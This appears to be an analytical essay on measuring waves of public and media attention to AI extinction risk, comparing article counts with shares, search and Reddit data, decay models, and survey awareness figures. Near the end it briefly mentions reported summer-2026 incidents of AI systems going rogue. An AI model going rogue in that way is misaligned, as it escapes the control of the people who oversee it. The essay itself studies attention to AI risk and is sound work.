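News coverage can be counted in articles, but a researcher still has to decide whether to divide that count by a total, such as all articles about AI. After ChatGPT's launch, the monthly average of AI articles in the data collected by Ryazanov and colleagues rose a little over sixfold, from 132 to 842. A subject's count could rise during that period while its share of AI coverage fell. If 5 of the 132 articles and 20 of the 842 were about extinction, the count would have quadrupled, but the share would have dropped from 3.8% to 2.4%. Something similar may have happened in Sweden, where *Setting the AI Agenda* found that articles on long-term risk increased much less than those on short-term risk.

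The size of the jump also depends on the outlet. Only about 1% of Fox News's AI articles in the dataset come from the six months before the launch, which implies a rise of about 99-fold. The same calculation gives about 28-fold for MSN and only threefold for BuzzFeed. The largest increases are probably exaggerated, because the team's search method may have favoured recent pages, but the outlets still differ widely.

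The size of the rise also depends on whether one counts articles or mentions. The number of articles rose 6.4-fold after the launch, while total mentions of AI rose about 8.6-fold because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times, up from 8.8 before the launch.

The article numbers follow the Google search curve, but the heights of their peaks differ. Ryazanov and colleagues describe search interest as rising by "several orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold. Stewart estimated a threefold rise in searches about AI, though over a different period. Ryazanov and colleagues' search data include "ChatGPT", which hardly anyone could have searched for before it existed, so the baseline is almost zero and any increase looks enormous.

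Growth in the archive can create a similar difference between counts and shares. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the number of company annual reports mentioning AI risk rose 23-fold, from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025. The collection had also grown, so the share rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%. The data for 2026 are incomplete and cover at most 339 such reports so far, so a raw count would show attention falling by nearly half, although the researchers think the rise is continuing.

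*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) provides a longer newspaper series. Shen searched *The Wall Street Journal* for articles containing at least one of 33 AI terms and one of 139 words related to risk or uncertainty. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. The share was low before 2016, so the series shows little trace of the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

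The query is far too broad to measure attention to catastrophe, because its risk words include "crisis", "fear" and "instability", which are common in financial news. Shen used a computer to sort the articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 discussed harm from AI. When Shen matched the remaining topics to a standard list of AI risks, the category for failures of AI systems, the closest to loss of control, received no weight.

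*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risk in 6.7% of North American articles about AI's negative impacts and 9.0% of European ones. If 6.7% of Shen's matching articles from 2025 were about existential risk, those articles would make up about 0.5% of everything the newspaper published that year. This estimate is rough because the two studies define AI risk differently.

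The share of all articles that discuss AI risk comes closest to measuring the height of a wave of attention, because it shows how much space the subject takes up in the news. The share of AI articles that discuss AI risk instead measures how often journalists present AI as dangerous when they write about it.

### Apocalypse in three newspapers

The news count that spans the most years comes from Erik Bleich and Christopher Star of Middlebury College, who described it in *The Conversation*. They collected articles containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* published from 1980 to 2023. After removing articles centred on religion or entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Almost none of those published through 2015 mentioned AI. In 2023, for the first time, more of the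 articles mentioned AI than nuclear war.

This is good evidence that the 2023 wave was higher than the one in 2014 and 2015, because the newspapers and the query are the same for both. It doesn't show how much higher, because the essay gives no yearly totals and the data behind it do not seem to be public. The overall total averages about 213 articles a year, or 71 per newspaper, spread over four subjects, so AI may have overtaken nuclear war by only a few dozen articles.

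The query may also have missed much of the early wave, because Musk's and Hawking's best-known lines from 2014 don't contain the word "apocalypse". The entertainment filter would have removed many articles about *Transcendence*. But the query would match a 2023 article about an "AI jobs apocalypse" that never mentioned human extinction.

### The waves in order

The table shows what each source says about the waves it covers. A dash means that there is no usable figure.

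| Source and measure | 2014–2015 | Spring 2023 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Conversation: apocalypse articles touching on AI | Almost none | Higher | – | – |
| Nerlich: articles on AI and "existential risk" | Lower | Higher | – | – |
| Shen: AI and risk words, as a share of all articles | Low | Higher | Probably highest | – |
| Imbrie and colleagues: "Killer Robots", as a share of AI articles | Highest of 2012–2020 | – | – | – |
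| Stewart: searches for AI alignment | Lower | Higher, before the pause letter | – | – |
| Trippenbach and colleagues: searches for "AI extinction" | – | Highest | Lower | – |
| Wikipedia: views of the article on existential risk from AI | – | Lower | Lower | Highest |

The table has no Wikipedia entry for the first wave because Wikipedia's current page-view data begin in July 2015. It has no row for social media because nobody has published a series that covers more than one wave with the same query. X began showing view counts only in December 2022, so Musk's 2014 tweet has no figure to compare with the 171 million views of Coxon's post.

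Attention was higher in 2023 than in 2014 and 2015 in both news and searches. The two seem to disagree about whether it was higher in 2023 or 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were higher in 2023, while Shen's upward trend suggests that the *Journal*'s share was higher in 2025. This disagreement may come mostly from the queries, because the search query is about extinction and the news query matches almost any worry that appears in an article about AI. Wikipedia is the only source in which September 2026 is higher than the earlier waves.

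The 2023 peak is higher than the 2015 peak in article counts and as a share of all articles, but it might not be higher as a share of AI articles. The Killer Robots frame's share fell after 2015, probably in large part because AI coverage grew so much. In an Austrian study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 appeared in 2018. For catastrophe's share of AI articles in 2023 to match its share in 2015, articles about catastrophe would have had to grow at least as fast as AI coverage. No study has applied the same query to both years to check whether they did.

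A researcher could use Media Cloud to make the missing comparison, dividing the number of stories on AI catastrophe first by the number of all stories and then by the number that mention AI, to see whether the order of the peaks by height changes.

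## How fast attention fell after each peak

The speed of a decline is easier to compare across sources than the height of a peak, because a half-life is measured in time and needs no common scale. But the half-life depends on the baseline, which changed a great deal between the waves.

### The half-life under three baselines

In an invented example, a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI catastrophe in the week of a warning, then 70, 60, 55 and 52 in the next four weeks. It had published 40 a week in the month before the warning, 10 a week six months earlier and 4 a week two years earlier. The halfway point is the average of the peak and the baseline.

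| Baseline | Articles a week | Halfway point | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month before | 40 | 70 | 1 week |
| Six months earlier | 10 | 55 | 3 weeks |
| Two years earlier | 4 | 52 | 4 weeks |

If coverage had levelled off at 60 in the second week, the first baseline would still give a half-life of one week. The other two would give none, because the count would never fall to 55 or 52.

The choice of baseline matters for spring 2023 because coverage of AI was already heavy before the pause letter. The weeks just before the letter are the better baseline for judging how long the letter's effect on attention lasted, while autumn 2022 is better for judging the whole wave.

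A smaller difficulty with daily data is that a count may first reach the halfway point on a Saturday only because newspapers print less at weekends. A seven-day average avoids this but spreads a one-day spike over a week.

### Exponential and power-law decline

Attention that falls exponentially loses the same proportion every day. If A₀ is the amount above the baseline at the peak, the amount t days later is

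A(t) = A₀e^(−λt)

and the half-life is ln 2 ÷ λ at every stage. This would happen if everyone who was interested had the same chance each day of losing interest.

Under a power law, the amount above the baseline is

A(t) = C ÷ tᵖ

and each halving takes longer than the last. With p = 1, attention halves between day 1 and day 2, again by day 4 and again by day 8. A single half-life therefore describes an exponential decline completely, but it says little about the tail of a power law.

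*Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) links the exponent p to how a burst of attention began. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after an outside shock, the Asian disaster of 26 December 2004, and faded slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" grew by word of mouth before the film's release and fell almost symmetrically afterwards.

Their model of views on YouTube has two ingredients. People who hear about a video wait before watching it, and the chance of a wait of length t is proportional to 1 ÷ t^(1+θ), where θ lies between 0 and 1. Each viewer then prompts some average number of others to watch. The model gives three kinds of burst:

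- After an outside shock, if each viewer prompts far fewer than one other, interest dies with the first viewers and p = 1 + θ.
- After an outside shock, if each viewer prompts about one other, recommendations keep the video alive and p = 1 − θ.
- With no shock and about one new viewer per viewer, views build up before the peak and p = 1 − 2θ.

Crane and Sornette tested this on eight months of viewing figures for nearly five million videos. About 90% of the videos had little activity or varied at random. They sorted the remaining 500,000 or so into three groups by the share of each video's views that fell on its busiest day: at least 80%, between 20% and 80%, or at most 20%. The most common exponents in these groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which match the model if θ is 0.4.

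The sorting partly produces this pattern, since a video that gets nearly all its views in one day must fall fast. The growth before the peak is better evidence, because it was not used to fit the exponents. Videos with exponents near 0.2 grew much more before the peak than the others, as the model predicts.

Coxon's post on X in September 2026 allows a rough check on another platform. It got just over half of its views on the first day, so the sorting rule would place it among the shocks that spread by recommendation, with an exponent of 0.6. With that exponent, 90 million views on the first day would have become more than 500 million by 25 September, but the reported total was about 170 million. An exponential decline with a half-life of just under a day fits much better. It gives 167 million views by the end of 13 September, when the reported total was 169 million, and levels off at 171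 million. The fit is loose because there are only four reported totals, two of them rounded. X also stops showing most people a post once it is a few days old, so the decline reflects X's feed at least as much as the public's interest.

### Newspapers let go more slowly

Traag, Reinanda and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of Media Attention*, looked for the same shapes in 140,263 newspaper articles, mostly about Indonesian politics, from roughly 2004 to 2012. For each of 9,467 people, they counted how often the person's name appeared each day in a sentence with someone else's. They lined up these daily counts on each person's busiest day, scaled them so that day equaled 1, and averaged them.

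A simple power law fitted the first weeks but not the later months, and an exponential fell too slowly at first. The best fit was a mixture, a power law with an exponential cut-off:

A(t) = 0.028 × t^(−0.34) × e^(−0.00055t)

One day after the busiest day, the curve is at about 3% of its peak. It then declines slowly, with the exponential part halving about every three and a half years. Some of the overnight drop is probably an artefact, because many of these people appeared only a few times, and the busiest day of someone who is rarely mentioned will always be far above the days around it.

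Newspaper attention also stayed higher after the peak than it had been before. Based on the separate curve that Traag and colleagues fitted to the growth, people appeared about 40% more often a year after their peak than a year before it. By contrast, an earlier study by Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg found that attention was lower after the peak than before.

Traag and colleagues suggest that issues arise at a steady rate, each setting off a quick burst of mentions. If coverage of AI risk works like this, attention to each warning would fade within days, while attention to the subject would fade over months or years. But they followed people rather than subjects, and a politician usually stays in office after a scandal and keeps appearing in the news.

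The next table shows how much attention would remain under each curve after one, three and twelve months, as a share of the level on the day after the peak.

| Curve | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life of one week | 6% | 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| Power law, p = 1.4 (shock that does not spread) | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Power law, p = 0.6 (shock that spreads) | 13% | 7% | 3% |
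| Power law, p = 0.2 (word of mouth) | 51% | 41% | 31% |
| Traag and colleagues' newspaper curve | 31% | 21% | 11% |

After a month, the exponential lies between two of the power laws, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a month of noisy data. After three months, the exponential is close to zero, while the slower curves are still well above it.

### When the platform changes

In spring 2023, users of the forum site Reddit protested widely after it changed what it charged for its data interface and outside apps came under pressure to shut down. The dispute overlapped with the extinction statement of 30 May, so a fall in posts about AI during those weeks is hard to interpret.

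*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) draws on 122,506 posts from April 2022 to February 2025 in 80 subreddits for artists and other creators. A language model sorted the conversations into themes and matched human coders 81% of the time.

| Theme | April 2023 | June 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools | 3,148 | 2,052 | −34.8% |
| Ethics and responsible use | 411 | 196 | −52.3% |
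| What AI can and can't do | Not given | Not given | More than −65% |

The ethics figures fell just as hundreds of experts were warning of extinction. But the other themes fell too, and Liu and colleagues think the protests probably reduced activity on the site, so the drop may not mean that people lost interest in the dangers of AI.

Other themes can help separate the two effects. If the dispute cut every theme by 34.8%, as much as talk about tools fell, it would have left 268 ethics conversations in June. Liu and colleagues found 196, which would mean a further, real fall of 27%. If the dispute instead cut every theme by as much as talk about AI's abilities fell, it would have left 144 or fewer, so ethics conversations would have held up better than expected. Neither comparison is clean, because GPT-4 came out in March and interest in testing it would have faded by June anyway.

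Ethics conversations did not recover after the dispute. There were 147 in December 2023, 64% fewer than in April. Users leaving or interest fading could explain the drop, but the counts alone can't distinguish the two. The December count was still about twice the 70 in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's launch. With October 2022 as the baseline, the halfway point of the decline is about 240, and the half-life was less than two months.

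These conversations are a poor proxy for discussion of extinction. Of those that Liu and colleagues coded by hand, the largest group was about AI's effects on jobs, creative work and education.

A forum can also shrink without any dispute. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) counted posts about AI of every kind on r/teenagers. Their share of submissions grew by a factor of 2.5, from 0.43% in 2023 to 2025 to 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026. The number of AI posts per month rose by only about two thirds, from 259 to 430, because the dataset has a third fewer submissions per month in 2026. Using the share corrects for this, but it would exaggerate the rise if the people who left were those who talked least about AI.

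Either way, talk about AI on the forum rose during 2024, reached about 400 posts a month by mid-2025 and stayed high. A query that picks up all talk of AI would therefore show no decline after 2025, even if every post about danger had disappeared.

### One, three and twelve months later

Only yearly figures are available for the wave of 2014 and 2015. The Killer Robots frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015 and must have dropped in 2016, because Imbrie and colleagues describe an uptick in 2017. They tentatively link the uptick to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that went viral that year. The share was far lower still by 2020, but the frame appeared 96 times that year, twice the average of the previous eight years. Attention therefore clearly fell as a share of AI articles, but may not have fallen in number of appearances.

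After spring 2023, searches for extinction risk fell back towards their average. They probably settled a little above their old level, since the series from Trippenbach and colleagues rises slowly. Broad news queries, such as Shen's for *The Wall Street Journal*, may show no fall.

Reddit data show the same decline over a longer period. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about societal collapse and existential threats made up 1.9% of the forum early on and 1.3% in the later figure, dated April 2025. Predictions about AI's future fell much further, from 5.6% to 1.7%, while posts on its effects on society and its controversies barely changed. The size of the fall in posts about existential threats is uncertain because the paper also gives a change factor of 0.91, a much smaller drop than the two percentages imply (1.3 ÷ 1.9 is 0.68).

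The series on "AI extinction" ends only a few weeks after its August 2025 bump, and that summer's plateau in searches for "AI risk" may not have been public attention at all. A three-month figure for the 2026 wave cannot be calculated before December.

| Wave and indicator | One month | Three months | Twelve months | Compared with the old baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: Killer Robots, share of AI articles | – | – | Lower | – |
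| 2023: X posts naming risk, danger or harm | Normal after one day; series ends after 15 days | – | – | Back to it |
| 2023: searches for "AI extinction" | – | – | Below the peak | Probably slightly above |
| 2023: ethics talk in creative subreddits | – | Down 52% after two months | Down 64% after eight months | About double |
| 2025: searches for "AI extinction" | – | – | – | – |
| 2026: views of Coxon's post | Under 1 million a day within a week | Not yet due | Not yet due | – |

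A dash means the series gives no usable figure. The biggest gap is in news, where none of these sources tracks articles about AI catastrophe month by month after the peaks of 2023, 2025 or 2026. The table therefore can't show whether newspaper coverage fell more slowly than Google searches, as the Indonesian study would suggest.

### Awareness after the attention has gone

Someone who read about the extinction statement in 2023 may never have searched for it again, but might still name AI if asked what could end humanity. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, has been asking Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" alone is not enough.

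| Round | Share naming AI | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 500, including Dutch residents |
| April 2023 | 12% | 350 |
| April 2024 | 15% | Not given separately |
| December 2025 | 24% | 300 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 300 |

All four sources are from the Existential Risk Observatory. *Paper summary* covers the first round and *AI x-risk in the news* covers the second. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and its update, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, cover the later rounds. The 7% figure is for Americans only.

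Between April 2023 and April 2024, searches for extinction risk rose and fell back, but awareness did not fall. It went from 12% to 15%, which is within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that it held steady. The next two increases are larger. With 300 people, the margin is about five percentage points either way, and the rise from 24% to 34% is bigger than chance would usually produce.

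The 34% figure predates Coxon's post. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests the increase may have come from faster AI progress and that summer's incidents of AI systems going rogue. It also thinks awareness may be rising about as fast as it did after ChatGPT's launch, but calls this speculative because it has only five data points.

The levels are less reliable than the trend. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and does not mention weighting the answers to match the population. One reader of its first study warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory says that some people don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little on its own.

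A British survey suggests that the Observatory's levels may be too high. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put almost the same question to 1,452 British adults. It also used Prolific, but weighted the answers by age, education, region, vote and other characteristics. It estimated that 9% would name AI, while the Observatory's figure for Britain is 19%, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Weighting may explain much of the gap. Coding may too, because Rethink Priorities has no rule that counts "computers" as AI.

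Readers also objected that a person could know about the risk from AI and still rank three others above it. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that this hardly matters, because few people have three other serious extinction worries. The British answers are evidence against that reply, since 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Because participants could name only three risks, AI could also rise when another fear faded. Covid was still a recent memory during the first round, so some later participants may have named AI where they would have named a pandemic in 2022.

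The Observatory's experiments give one reason why awareness might outlast attention. In its first study, participants answered the question before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger of AI. On average, 40% moved AI up their list or added it. In the April 2023 round, the figure was 52% for an article in *The Economist* and about 30% for items from Fox News. But participants gave their second answer immediately afterward, and the Observatory did not test how long the effect lasted. It cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

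Repeated surveys of different people can't settle this either. A steady 12% to 15% could mean that those who learned about the risk in spring 2023 remembered it, or that many forgot while others heard of it for the first time. Telling these possibilities apart would require asking the same people twice.
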